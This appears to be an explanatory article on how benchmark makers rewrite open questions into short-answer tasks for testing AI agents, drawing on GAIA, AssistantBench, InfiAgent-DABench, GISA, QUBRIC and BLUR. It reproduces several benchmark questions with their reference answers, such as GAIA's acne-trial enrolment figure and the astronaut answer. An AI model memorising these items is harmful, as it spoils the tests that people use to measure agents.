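# Rewriting open questions as short-answer tasks for testing AI agents

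## Why agents are tested on questions with one short answer

An AI agent is an AI model that takes several steps with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, before it answers. Agents look up facts, read files, do calculations and write reports, and the people who build or buy them want to know how often the results are right. They usually measure this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

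Much of what people ask agents is open, meaning that several different responses could satisfy the question. Someone who asks which acne treatments have good evidence behind them might be well served by a paragraph, a table or a list of studies, and two careful readers could disagree about which response was best. Many benchmarks avoid that disagreement by using closed questions, worded so that only one short answer is correct. The benchmark's makers store that answer as the reference answer. When the agent stops, a grader extracts the answer from its final response (the last message it returns) and compares it with the reference answer.

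The grader may be a fixed program that compares the text of the two answers, which is called string matching. Its strictest form, exact match, accepts only identical text, usually after normalisation, which removes differences that should not count, such as capitals or currency signs. The grader may instead be a model judge, a separate language model prompted to decide whether the response is correct, a method OpenAI describes in its developer documentation. Both kinds of grader sometimes mark a correct response wrong (a false negative) or a wrong response correct (a false positive).

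Scoring answers by comparing short strings predates AI agents. SQuAD, a reading test of more than 100,000 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2016, required systems to pick a phrase out of a passage. It scored them by exact match and by word F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. SQuAD gave systems the passage that contained the answer, whereas an agent has to search for the answer.

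The GAIA (General AI Assistants) benchmark made the format common for agents. In November 2023, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues released *GAIA* with 466 questions that people had written and answered. They published about a third of the answers and withheld the other 300 for a public ranking. The questions have three levels. Level 1 needs at most one tool and roughly five steps, Level 2 needs a combination of tools and five to ten steps, and Level 3 has no upper limit on tools or steps.

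### One question from start to score

The conference version of *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) includes the working notes for one Level 1 question, so readers can follow a task from start to finish.

Suppose a person has read that *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, may have something to do with acne, and asks an assistant how big the study on this was. That is an open question. There may be more than one study, and "how big" could refer to the people the researchers planned to recruit, the people they did recruit, or only those who had acne. (This looser version is an illustration; GAIA's annotators wrote their questions in closed form from the start.)

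The GAIA question asks for the "actual enrollment count" of the clinical trial on *H. pylori* in patients with acne vulgaris "from Jan-May 2018", "as listed on the NIH website" (the US National Institutes of Health). The word "actual" rules out a recruitment target, the dates rule out other trials, and the named website rules out any number a journal article might give.

The reference answer is 90. The annotator who wrote the question reached it in eight steps and eight minutes, using only a browser. They searched for the NIH site, searched within it for "h pylori acne", clicked through to the clinical trials, checked the date, then switched to a different view of the record and scrolled down to the enrolment line. Eight steps is more than Level 1 nominally allows, but the authors treat the levels as approximate. Another annotator answered independently and also got 90.

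An agent receives the question and formatting instructions. It may report its reasoning at any length, but it must finish with "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units unless the question asks for them. The agent may still do poorly. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* reproduces a run in which a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, tried this question.

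The model searched once, and the results included the right registry record, NCT03411733. It answered 100 without checking the enrolment figure in that record. The 2025 paper's notes on the run attribute the error to a single generic search and an unverified conclusion.

The tester passes the text after "FINAL ANSWER" to the comparison program. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, keeps this program online with the ranking. Because the reference answer here is a number, the program removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, tries to convert the rest into a number, and checks whether it equals 90. Answers of "90" and "90.0" pass, and "100" fails.

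"90 patients" fails too, because the program cannot convert the word "patients". This is a false negative: anyone reading the answer would call it right, although the instructions ask for a bare number. The program can also accept a wrong answer. The trial measured how common the infection was, and an agent that misread the question and answered "90%" would pass, because the program removes the percent sign before it compares the answers.

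Each answer is marked right or wrong, and the benchmark score is the percentage marked right. On the 165 public questions that most researchers now use, one answer changes the score by 0.6 of a percentage point.

### The case for short factual answers

Mialon and colleagues chose questions with one short answer because they distrusted the alternatives available in 2023. People can grade long responses, but they are slow, and grading costs more when a response is longer or takes more skill to judge. The examples they gave were a book written by an AI and solutions to mathematical problems that only a few people in the world can solve.

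Model judges were cheaper but, at the time, weak. The usual judge was GPT-4, which was often more capable than the model being tested, so the method could not help when the model being tested was the strongest available. Judges were also biased, for example toward whichever response came first, and their errors could be hard to spot. GPT-4 without tools got none of GAIA's Level 3 questions right, so it could hardly have graded answers to them from its own knowledge.

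This objection is weaker when the judge has a reference answer. Mialon and colleagues themselves observed that verifying an answer is often faster than deriving it, and suggested that judges might one day grade an agent's plans as well. Some researchers now combine the methods. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) grades GAIA answers with both answer matching and a semantic check.

Multiple-choice answers would have been as easy to grade as short answers, but an agent can reason badly and still choose the right option. A number such as 90, or a surname, is much harder to guess. GAIA compares its tasks to "proof of work" in computing, where a machine must do a long calculation whose result anyone can check immediately. In GAIA, the agent must find and combine information, and a few lines of code can check its answer.

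Easy grading matters because grading has to be repeated. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes in its developer documentation that writing questions and reference answers is mostly one-time work, while every new run of the test has to be graded. Each GAIA question took about two hours of annotator time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports 5,907 completed attempts at 139 of the questions, scored with GAIA's own program and no model judge. Grading them by hand at one minute each would have taken nearly 100 hours.

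The method also suits some kinds of question well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends exact match for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. It describes string checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer is not in the expected form.

### Where GAIA scores stand

By late 2026 the best systems match or exceed the human score on GAIA. The top entry on GAIA's official ranking, dated 3 June 2026, scored 93.36% on the questions with hidden answers. The system, from CustomGPT.ai, combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. The organisers have closed the separate ranking for the public questions, calling it "no longer informative".

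In 2023, GPT-4 scored 15% overall using plugins that the researchers chose by hand for each question, while people scored 92%. An agent built on Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, has since scored 64.85% on the public questions, the best result in a Princeton ranking, *GAIA Benchmark*.

| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, 2023 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% | Mialon and colleagues |
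| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% | Mialon and colleagues |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4 (public questions) | 71.70% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 64.85% | *GAIA Benchmark* |
| CustomGPT.ai system, June 2026 (hidden answers) | 97.85% | 91.82% | 87.76% | 93.36% | GAIA |

These rows are an imperfect measure of progress in models, because the official ranking shows only each system's best run and the question sets differ. Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and organises its steps. When Starace held the questions fixed and varied the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7's score on Level 2 ranged from 56% to 84%, excluding attempts affected by a software fault. Part of that gap may come from the tools, since the weakest scaffold used a different kind of browser. The best results in the study were 84.9% on Level 1, with GPT-5.5, and 86.0% on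 Level 2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Starace cautions that models may have memorised some of the public answers.

Changing the model inside a fixed agent can also change its score. In *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), the same agent scored 67.88% on the public questions with GPT-4.1 and 81.21% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores that companies report for their own products need some care. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) withdraws a company's earlier figure of 77.6% after its researchers re-graded 803 stored runs with the official program.

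### What the added detail costs

A question whose answer a program can grade may differ from the question a person had. For example, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the acne trial's registry record, *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris*, lists 90 participants in two groups, acne patients and healthy volunteers. So 90 is the correct answer to the closed question but the wrong number for a reader who wants to know how many people with acne the researchers tested. A helpful agent would point this out. GAIA's rules let it do so in the text before its final answer, where the remark earns no credit, but the program marks the final answer wrong if it includes the remark.

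The dates "Jan-May 2018" are also a problem. AI Analytics, which hosts another copy of the record under the same title, lists the trial as running from March 2017 to March 2018. The record was last updated on 2 May 2018, so the annotator may have mistaken dates in the record's history for the trial's dates. The annotators still agreed on 90, but an agent that took "Jan-May 2018" literally would have some reason to reject the right trial.

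In any short-answer test, each detail that makes a question gradable can also make it less like what people ask. For example, a Level 3 question in GAIA about two astronauts in a NASA photograph includes details that hardly anyone would type to an assistant: a cut-off month, a rounding rule, an exclusion for astronauts who never flew, and an instruction to put a semicolon between the name and the number.

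Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions seem unnatural because they include the details needed to leave only one correct answer. They write that a real user would ask an under-specified question, and a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or keeping the most trustworthy one. They judged both behaviours difficult to evaluate factually and left them for future work.

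## Choosing an open question and rewriting it to have one answer

A benchmark's makers first have to decide whether an open question can be reworded to have a single short answer, since some can't. If it can, they add detail until every careful reader would reach the same answer.

### Screening out questions that cannot be closed

For *ASSISTANTBENCH*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) collected searches that people had recently needed to do and turned them into a test for agents that browse the web. Each task had to meet a real need, take a person at least several minutes, and have an answer that a program could verify and that was unlikely to change quickly.

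The researchers sent a survey to 20 people they could contact directly, so that they could explain the conditions and discuss the tasks. The survey asked for the question, the answer and, where possible, the context in which the person had needed it. The researchers received 128 tasks and kept 72, from 18 participants.

Some of the dropped tasks depended on current information. One person wanted the cheapest ticket for *The Lion King* in New York that night, and another asked whether any Billy Joel concert that year still had tickets under $100 without a restricted view. Adding a date would not have helped much, because ticket sites rarely keep a public record of past availability, so nobody could check the answer later. AssistantBench does include a question about the lowest price of a single-family house sold in Seattle's Queen Anne district in January 2023, because records of house sales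 remain available.

Other tasks had too many answers. One participant planning a trip to Barcelona asked which venues had Gaudí statues and were free to visit. AssistantBench accepts at most five answers to a question. That limit depends on the answer format, however, and *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tables that average about 46 entries. A long answer can work if the writer can tell when the list is complete, which is hard for a loose category such as "venues".

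Yoran and colleagues then enlarged the set, partly by showing the first tasks to paid crowdworkers as templates, which produced 102 more tasks. For example, a crowdworker could change the actor, length or streaming service in a question about the highest-rated Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix. The new question keeps most of the detail that gave the original a single answer, but its writer still has to find the new answer and check for ties.

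To collect professional tasks, the researchers recruited 35 specialists through Prolific, a service that finds paid participants for studies. The specialists named websites they used at work. The researchers removed sites that needed a login or involved little interaction, then asked the specialists for tasks on the rest. When the researchers added something to a task, such as a date, they checked with the specialist that the task still reflected a real need. The final benchmark has 214 tasks: 70 from the first survey, 102 from crowdworkers and 42 that need expertise, including two moved from the first survey.

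Some questions fail the screen because the answer is not text. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on data analysis with questions about CSV files (tables stored as plain text). It leaves out charting tasks because the result is usually a picture, even though the professional analysts interviewed for the paper considered charts critical to the work.

They considered two ways to grade charts. A grader could inspect the code that drew the chart, but the code may not show whether the chart came out right. A model that reads images could look at the chart, but they judged the models of the time too inaccurate and too expensive. A closed question can still cover some of what a chart shows. For example, one benchmark question asks how many values of a stock-market volatility index fall into each of six ranges, so the agent returns six whole numbers without drawing anything.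 This tests counting, but not whether the agent can make a readable chart.

Mialon and colleagues put their screen into the instructions for GAIA's question writers. The writers received sample questions and the following requirements:

- Base the question on a source of truth, such as Wikipedia. For Levels 2 and 3, combining several sources works well.
- Make sure the answer does not already exist on the internet in plain text.
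- Make sure the answer is a number or at most a few words.
- Make sure the answer will not change with time, and consider whether the source might be deleted.
- Make sure the question is unambiguous.
- Make sure the question is interesting, in the sense that an assistant able to answer it would help you a lot.
- Make sure a person can answer it in a reasonable amount of time.
- Check the website's robots.txt file, in which owners state which pages automated programs may visit. (The researchers added this requirement later.)

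The source could also be an attached file or, for a puzzle, the question itself. The researchers gave no fixed list of permitted sources, because they wanted varied questions. The writers seem to have applied the second requirement loosely. The enrolment figure of 90 in the acne question appears in plain text in the trial's registry record, so the requirement can only have meant that the answer should take some searching to find.

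### The steps of a rewrite

A question that passes the screen usually still has several defensible answers. The steps below combine what these benchmarks do. Their order matters because, for example, a writer cannot check for ties before deciding which source to use and which items count.

1. **Name the source.** Reputable sources often disagree, so the question has to state which one counts. AssistantBench asks for film ratings "according to IMDB" and for some house sales "according to Zillow". The writer should open the source and find the answer in it before naming it.
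2. **Fix the date or version.** Web pages change. Mialon and colleagues warn that a question is ambiguous if it relies on a page whose other versions give different information, and they advise stating the page's date.
3. **Fix the scope.** The question should state which places, people or items count and which do not. An AssistantBench question about restaurants near Washington Square Park leaves out those that only sell takeaway food.
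4. **Fix the method.** Vague words need a definition and calculations need a formula. In a question about rain in Seattle, a rainy day means one with at least 0.5 mm of precipitation.
5. **Settle ties and order.** If two items could share first place, the question needs a rule for choosing between them. If the answer has several parts, it needs a rule for arranging them. A GAIA question about the colours of an object in the film *Goldfinger* asks for them in alphabetical order.
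6. **Fix the unit and rounding.** An amount in dollars and the same amount in euros are different strings, and so are 14.3 and 14.29.
7. **State the output format.** The agent needs to know whether to return a number, a surname, a list or named fields. For a question about postage, AssistantBench asks for a record with two fields, "sender" and "price (usd)".

Some questions don't need every step. The question writer doesn't have to specify which version of a file to use if the file comes with the question, or how to order the answer if it is a single number.

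Yoran and colleagues show one question before and after rewriting. A participant had asked for the nearest outlet with as many as possible of four shops (Columbia, Lululemon, Ted Baker and Michael Kors). The published question asks which outlets in Ontario have all four. "Nearest" depended on where the participant was, so the researchers replaced it with "in Ontario". They also replaced "as many as possible", which requires ranking the outlets, with a condition that each outlet either meets or fails. The new question no longer involves a choice between a close outlet with three of the shops and a distant one with four.

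The Seattle question asks for the percentage chance of a rainy day in the first week of September, based on the years 2020 to 2023. The writer didn't name a weather service or give a rounding rule, so the question allows more than one answer. The reference answer is 14.20%, but four rainy days out of the 28 in those weeks would be 14.29%, so the writer may have truncated the number instead of rounding it. AssistantBench gives partial credit for close numbers, so an agent that answered 14.29% would lose almost no credit, though it would fail under exact match.

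### Two GAIA questions, clause by clause

One of GAIA's published examples, a Level 2 question that comes with an image, begins "If this whole pint is made up of ice cream". Without this condition, an agent could reasonably exclude any biscuit or fruit in the tub before working out the proportion of fat.

The question then asks how far the pint is above or below "the US federal standards for butterfat content". This excludes state rules, other countries' rules and whatever the manufacturer means by "premium". It specifies the standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020", which excludes later versions of the page and also the regulation itself, if the two differ. The last sentence requires a plus or minus sign and a number with one decimal place. The reference answer is +4.6.

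The phrase "how many percent above or below" the standard the pint is remains ambiguous, because it could mean percentage points or a relative difference. The US minimum for ice cream is 10% butterfat, so a pint with 14.6% is 4.6 percentage points above the minimum, but also 46% above it. An agent that measured such a pint correctly and chose the second reading would answer +46.0 and fail. Writing "percentage points" would have prevented this.

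The Level 3 question about two astronauts needs more detail because it has more steps. The agent has to identify a person in a photograph, find the astronaut group in which NASA selected that person, and compare how long the group's members spent in space.

| Wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day on 2006 January 21" | Other photographs of two astronauts |
| "one appearing much smaller than the other" | The other person in the photograph, once the question refers to "the smaller astronaut" |
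| "As of August 2023" | Time spent in space on later flights |
| "the NASA Astronaut Group that the smaller astronaut was a member of" | Astronauts from other groups, including crewmates on the same mission |
| "Exclude any astronauts who did not spend any time in space" | Members with zero minutes |
| "rounded to the nearest minute" | Answers with seconds or decimal places |
| A last name, a semicolon and the number of minutes | Full names, other separators and whole sentences |

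The reference answer is "White; 5876", where 5876 is the time in minutes (97 hours and 56 minutes). The question has to exclude astronauts who never flew because Edward White's group included Elliot See, who died before his first flight and would otherwise have had the least time in space. The cut-off date doesn't affect the answer for this group, whose members last flew decades ago, but it would for a recent group. Mialon and colleagues name a source for the photograph but none for the flight times, so the question has one answer only if the available sources agree to the minute.

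### A worked example with five ages

Suppose a file lists five people's ages as 20, 30, 40, missing and 60, and a user asks an agent how spread out the ages are.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of the values from their mean. To calculate it, the agent subtracts the mean from each value, squares the differences, adds them up, divides by a count and takes the square root. The two common versions use different counts. The population standard deviation divides by the number of values, *n*, and suits data that cover the whole group of interest. The sample standard deviation divides by *n* − 1 and suits data from a sample of a larger group.

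The agent also has to decide how to handle the missing age. If it leaves it out, four values remain, with a mean of 37.5. The squared differences from the mean are 306.25, 56.25, 6.25 and 506.25, which add up to 875. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 17.08, while dividing by 4 instead gives 14.79.

If the agent instead fills the gap with the median of the known ages, 35, the five ages have a mean of 37. The squared differences from the mean add up to 880, so the sample standard deviation is 14.83 and the population standard deviation is 13.27. Analysts also fill gaps with the mean, and poorly written software may read an empty cell as zero.

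| Treatment of the missing age | Sample standard deviation | Population standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 17.08 | 14.79 |
| Fill it with the median, 35 | 14.83 | 13.27 |
| Fill it with the mean, 37.5 | 14.79 | 13.23 |
| Read it as zero | 22.36 | 20.00 |

Most of these numbers are defensible answers to the user's question, and an agent's answer may depend on the software it uses. The standard deviation function in Python's pandas library skips missing values and divides by *n* − 1, so it returns 17.08. NumPy's function for data with missing values divides by *n* and returns 14.79.

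A closed question whose only answer is 17.08 could read as follows:

> The Age column in the attached file ages.csv has five rows, one of them empty. Leave out the empty row. What is the sample standard deviation of the remaining ages, dividing by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of ages present? Answer in years, rounded to two decimal places, in the form @age_sd[number].

The reference answer is @age_sd[17.08]. The source is the file supplied with the question, so it needs no date. The second sentence sets the scope, and the third sets the method by naming the version and its divisor. The last sentence sets the unit, rounding and format. The answer is a single number, so the question doesn't need to specify an order.

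The table also shows why a writer should calculate the likely wrong answers. The number 14.79 appears twice because filling a gap with the mean adds nothing to the squared differences but raises the count by one. If the question had asked for the population standard deviation without the missing value, an agent that disobeyed both instructions would still have passed. Rounding to one decimal place would also have let 14.83 pass, since both numbers become 14.8. None of the other methods in the table gives 17.08.

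Sometimes a writer can avoid most of this by asking for a different quantity. The difference between the highest and lowest recorded age is 40 whether the agent ignores the missing age or fills it in with the mean or median. That question would be much shorter, but it would test less.

### Using a model to add the constraints

Writing such questions by hand is slow, so Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 do it with a method they call format-prompting. Their public set has 257 questions about 52 CSV files from GitHub.

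The files were too large to fit whole in a prompt, so GPT-3.5 first described each one, listing its columns, data types and missing values. GPT-4 then wrote open questions from the description and a list of topics, such as correlation and outlier detection, that the researchers had drawn from interviews with analysts. For each file, it wrote three simple questions, then three complex ones, then three that were even more complex. Keeping them in one conversation helped prevent repeats.

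A second prompt instructed GPT-4 to give each open question a single answer by adding constraints and an output format, while keeping the question itself unchanged. The constraints had to be complete enough that "students" would not have to make any assumption or choose any statistical method themselves. The output format consisted of slots, such as @mean_fare[mean_fare_value], with the type, range and rounding of each value. A program can find the slots in a response and compare their contents with the reference answer.

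The prompt included a model example about two properties of songs, danceability and energy. Its constraints require the agent to calculate the Pearson correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and test for statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The agent must then label the relationship "linear" if the result is significant and the coefficient is at least 0.5 in absolute value, "nonlinear" if the result is significant but the coefficient is smaller, and "none" otherwise.

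These rules leave only one answer, but they are statistically unsound. A small coefficient can come from a weak linear relationship, so it does not show that the relationship is curved. An agent would have to ignore this to get the mark. Constraints can make an answer unique even when it is wrong, so whoever writes or approves them needs to know the subject.

One of the resulting questions asks for the mean, median and standard deviation of *Titanic* passengers' fares in each of three classes, and for an interpretation of the results. The constraints specify the population standard deviation and two decimal places, the same kind of choice as in the age example. The printed reference answer contains eight of the nine numbers required and omits the third-class median. There is no slot for the interpretation, so an agent gets no credit for providing it.

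To get the reference answers, the researchers put each closed question to OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis, a version of ChatGPT that can run code, three times. They kept an answer only if it was the same every time. Human experts then reviewed the files, questions and answers, and 85% of the samples passed. Two of the rejected questions went wrong in different ways:

- One asked for a model that predicts the "Type" column of a table and specified the algorithm, the split of the data and four measures of success. Every row had the same type, so the reference answer was a perfect 1.0000 on all four measures. The answer was unique, but the task was pointless.
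- The volatility question mentioned earlier asked about values "on the given dates" and gave no dates. GPT-4 had fixed the method and the format but had left the scope open.

GPT-4 was nevertheless good at this part of the work. Experts rated anonymous questions from 1 to 5 on how strictly the wording limited the answer. GPT-4's questions averaged 4.74, and questions by people with data analysis skills averaged 4.14. The two groups scored almost the same on how natural and reasonable the questions were, at 4.70 and 4.66.

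### Refining a question into an item, set, list or table

Zhu and colleagues had people do the rewriting for their benchmark, GISA, which has 373 questions. To come up with questions, annotators first browsed websites on topics such as politics, sport and music and noted whatever they became curious about. For instance, an annotator reading about President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law might wonder whether South Korea had a precedent for it.

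The annotator then turns each seed question into exactly one formal question and chooses one of four answer formats: an item (a single value), a set (several values in any order), a list (several values in a fixed order), or a table (rows and named columns). If more than one format fits, the annotator picks the most appropriate.

The answer's format determines what else the annotator must specify in the question. A list needs a sorting rule, such as alphabetical order by name. A table needs exact column names and a main column to sort by. If two rows could have the same value in that column, the annotator has to add more sorting columns until only one order is possible. For example, a table of countries sorted by number of medals might need "then by number of gold medals, then alphabetically".

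Annotators also run a quick search to make sure that no web page already gives the complete answer. Asking for the number of South Korean presidents fails this check because search engines often display the answer directly. The researchers instead ask for a table of all the presidents that shows whether each declared martial law while in office. The agent must list the presidents and then research each one. Annotators label every question as either live or stable for at least three years, and the researchers update the answers to live questions monthly.

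If an annotator later finds that the information is inaccessible or that a conflict between sources can't be resolved, the question goes back for another rewrite. Each question took more than an hour of human work on average, from first idea to final check.

Of the 373 questions, 253 require a table as the answer. With a table, a program can grade a fairly broad question, close to what a person might want from a research assistant. But the writer has to make more decisions, because every cell must have only one correct answer. For the table of presidents, the writer must decide whether acting presidents count, whether someone who served several terms gets one row or several, and whether martial law in a single region counts.

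### Narrowing a question around a known answer

In GISA, annotators write the question first, then find the answer. A writer can also choose the answer first and narrow the question until it leads there. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do this. Its questions are meant for training models, and it grades responses with rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria, so the expected answers are not single strings. The rewriting method still applies to short-answer tests because it also requires each question to have one core answer.

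The procedure starts with an open question and answers to it from four strong models. The researchers extract key points from these answers. A key point is a single piece of knowledge that a full answer should contain. They prioritize questions on which the models disagree.

A rewriting model then receives the question, a reference answer and the key points. It must choose at most two key points and add constraints until the question covers a strict subset of the original. The new question must be answerable from the chosen points alone, and those points must be the only valid core answer. The model also writes an ideal answer of fewer than 200 words.

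The final version of the question describes a situation, such as a doctor reading test results, and includes the facts needed to reason about it. Some questions give two to four competing explanations, with details that rule out all but one. The question also limits the length of the response, for example to two or three sentences, so that an agent cannot hedge by listing every possibility.

Another prompt checks each result. The key points must still answer the new question correctly, the description must not reveal the answer, the constraints must not contradict each other, and the difficulty must match the intended level. The researchers discard any question that fails a check.

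For comparison, they also had a model narrow the same questions without key points. One user had originally asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". The unanchored rewrite asked for the upper limit of the normal testosterone range for men aged 20 to 50 according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. It looks like a good closed question because it specifies a source, a date and an age range, and has a numerical answer.

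A model wrote six criteria for grading the responses, including that a response must give the figure as 916 ng/dL and must attribute it to the guideline. The researchers tested the criteria on four responses, and every response failed all six, so the criteria could not separate better responses from worse ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other cases, where the rewriting model had referred to material, such as a glossary or a complaint email, that was not in the original task. Because there were no facts to check responses against, the criteria tended to reward responses for refusing to answer.

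The researchers attribute such failures to invented references. The testosterone case is probably a little different, since the Endocrine Society did publish a guideline on testosterone treatment in 2018, but the researchers describe no step in which any model opened it. The rewriting model probably added a source because sources make questions look specific, and nobody had confirmed that the source answered that exact question. GAIA's writers also name sources, but they visit the page and record the answer before anyone else sees the question.

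The anchored rewrite is about a sports medicine consultant who finds a morning testosterone level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. The criteria required a response to include ruling out natural causes and checking for outside sources of the hormone. The four responses differed on ten of the 13 criteria. The new question is easier to grade but somewhat further from what the user wanted to know.

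Anchoring also helped modestly in training. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test of response quality, a model trained on anchored questions scored 76.5. The same model scored 73.6 when trained on questions that described situations without key points, and 67.1 when the rewriting only tidied the wording. Most of the gain over tidying came with the narrower, situation-based questions, and adding key points raised the score by about three more.

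For a short-answer test, a writer could use the same procedure but choose a single key point that is a name, date or number. The writer would then have to confirm it in a source the agent can open, because four models can agree on a wrong answer.

### Requests that already have one answer

Some vaguely worded questions have only one answer because the person asking has a particular thing in mind, such as a book whose title they have forgotten. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) presents BLUR, a test built from 573 of these tip-of-the-tongue requests.

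Online forums have many such requests, but the researchers saw problems with using them. Several items may fit a forum post, and nobody knows how many. Replies often give an answer without explaining how the person found it, and models may have seen both the post and the reply in training.

The researchers instead asked 12 annotators to think of something whose name they had struggled to remember. Each annotator described everything they could recall, as they would to a friend or an online forum, and could attach a picture, a sound recording or a video. They then searched for the item and recorded each step, including wrong turns. The instructions resembled GAIA's and required an answer that was unambiguous, at most a few words long and not already on the internet in plain text.

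A second annotator, the validator, received only the request and tried to identify the item. If the validator's answer matched the writer's, the request went into the test. If not, the validator saw the writer's answer and search steps, and the researchers kept the request only if the validator accepted that answer and could explain their own mistake. The researchers edited the requests in the test only to correct typing errors and make the formatting consistent.

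In one of the published examples, a person remembers a 2017 book with a snowman looking over some mountains on its cover. The book had something to do with the search for knowledge, and its author, whose name they forget, also co-wrote *Conversaciones para Triunfar*. The answer is *Hho the Snowman: The Great Journey*. The request doesn't specify a source, rounding rule or scope, but an agent can find the author through the other book and confirm the title from the year and cover.

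The researchers put a standard text around each request to supply two missing details, the date the user asked (15 December 2024) and the required format of the final answer (a short string). The date matters because a later book or film could match the same description. Putting these details in the surrounding text leaves the person's own words almost unchanged.

Even so, some answers are poorly suited to exact match. In one request, a person asks for the name and address of a bank they once visited in Ibadan, Nigeria, and provides a photograph of the building opposite. The reference answer is "Zenith Bank: 108, Lagos bye-pass Challenge, Ibadan". A correct response could punctuate or abbreviate that address differently, and CH-Wang and colleagues use a model judge to compare the answers.

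## Checking that only one answer is right

A writer can follow every rewriting step and still produce an ambiguous question, because the writer already knows what it means. Mialon and colleagues found that ambiguities are "rarely obvious to the creator of a question". Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, give two causes. One is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something. The other is solution fixation, where people who have solved a problem one way tend to think the choices they made were obvious.

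In one task from BixBench, a test of agents on biological data, agents must find "all significantly differentially expressed genes", meaning genes whose activity differs reliably between groups of samples. The program that produced the reference answer first removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the question doesn't mention. An agent that keeps them may get a different answer. Experts who later reviewed the task missed this. Tu and colleagues think this is probably because the program's author knew there was a good scientific reason for the removal.

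The writer rereading their own question is therefore a weak check. Someone who hasn't seen the answer has only the wording to go on, so they have to make each choice themselves. If they choose differently from the writer, they will often get a different answer, and the writer can then find out why.

### Two new solvers for each GAIA question

Mialon and colleagues gave each of 623 newly written questions to two annotators who had not written it. The annotators answered independently.

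| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both annotators agreed with the writer | 55% |
| One agreed and the other did not | 27% |
| Neither agreed | 18% |

An annotator's answer may differ from the writer's because the question is ambiguous or because someone made a mistake, so the form asked annotators for the cause of any mismatch. The researchers counted a question as valid if both annotators agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. By this rule, 68% of the questions were valid, which implies that human error explains roughly half of the cases in which only one annotator agreed.

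The researchers repaired the other questions where they could, usually with a simple fix, and removed the rest. About 424 of the 623 questions (68%) needed no repair, and the released benchmark has 466, so it probably includes some 40 repaired questions. The estimate of two hours' work per question covers writing, both checks and any repairs.

The share of valid questions was 75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. Longer questions give the writer more chances to leave something out. As a rough illustration, suppose a careful reader has a 5% chance at each step of making a different choice from the writer. The reader would then follow the writer's path through five steps 77% of the time, ten steps 60% of the time and 15 steps 46% of the time.

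GAIA's human score of 92% comes from the same annotators but counts only their answers to valid questions, so ambiguous questions don't lower it. Mialon and colleagues accept that some ambiguity may remain in the released questions, which could lower agents' scores.

The check also misses assumptions that everyone involved shares. All the annotators worked in the United States, and the ice cream question kept its unclear wording, "how many percent above or below". Mialon and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter if a question is ambiguous only to a perfectly logical computer, because an assistant should understand people. That is reasonable, but it means a question counts as valid if people with similar backgrounds read it the same way.

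### Three runs of one model

Hu and colleagues used a check that takes less effort for InfiAgent-DABench, requiring three matching answers from one model. Experts then judged the samples on six criteria and passed 85% of them. They found that 94% had constraints strict enough to leave one answer and 93% had a correct reference answer. The failure rates for the six criteria add up to 24%, so some of the 15% that failed must have had more than one fault.

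The 85% isn't comparable with GAIA's 68% because GAIA's annotators answered first drafts, while these experts assessed samples that had already passed the three-run rule. The more useful figure is the 7% of reference answers that the experts judged incorrect even though the model had given each one three times.

Runs of one model tend to agree because they share the same training and often the same software defaults. An agent that uses pandas to answer the earlier question about five ages could return 17.08 every time, although 14.79 is also defensible. If a question has two equally natural readings, three people choosing independently would all pick the same one only a quarter of the time. A model that picks one reading 95% of the time would give three matching answers in about 86% of cases, so the ambiguity would usually go unnoticed.

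Rerunning a fixed program is an even weaker check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines OpenExempt, which tests whether models can work out how much of a debtor's property the law protects. For one car, the benchmark gives $4,450 as the maximum that one rule can protect, but its final answer protects $8,200 under the same rule. Rerunning the valuation code reproduces the published figures, including the inconsistent ones.

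### How ambiguity returns

Researchers had evidence that ordinary questions often have several answers before they began testing agents. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) used 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Earlier researchers had assumed that each had a single answer. For the development and test questions, two workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, and a third person checked their lists. More than half of these questions had at least two answers.

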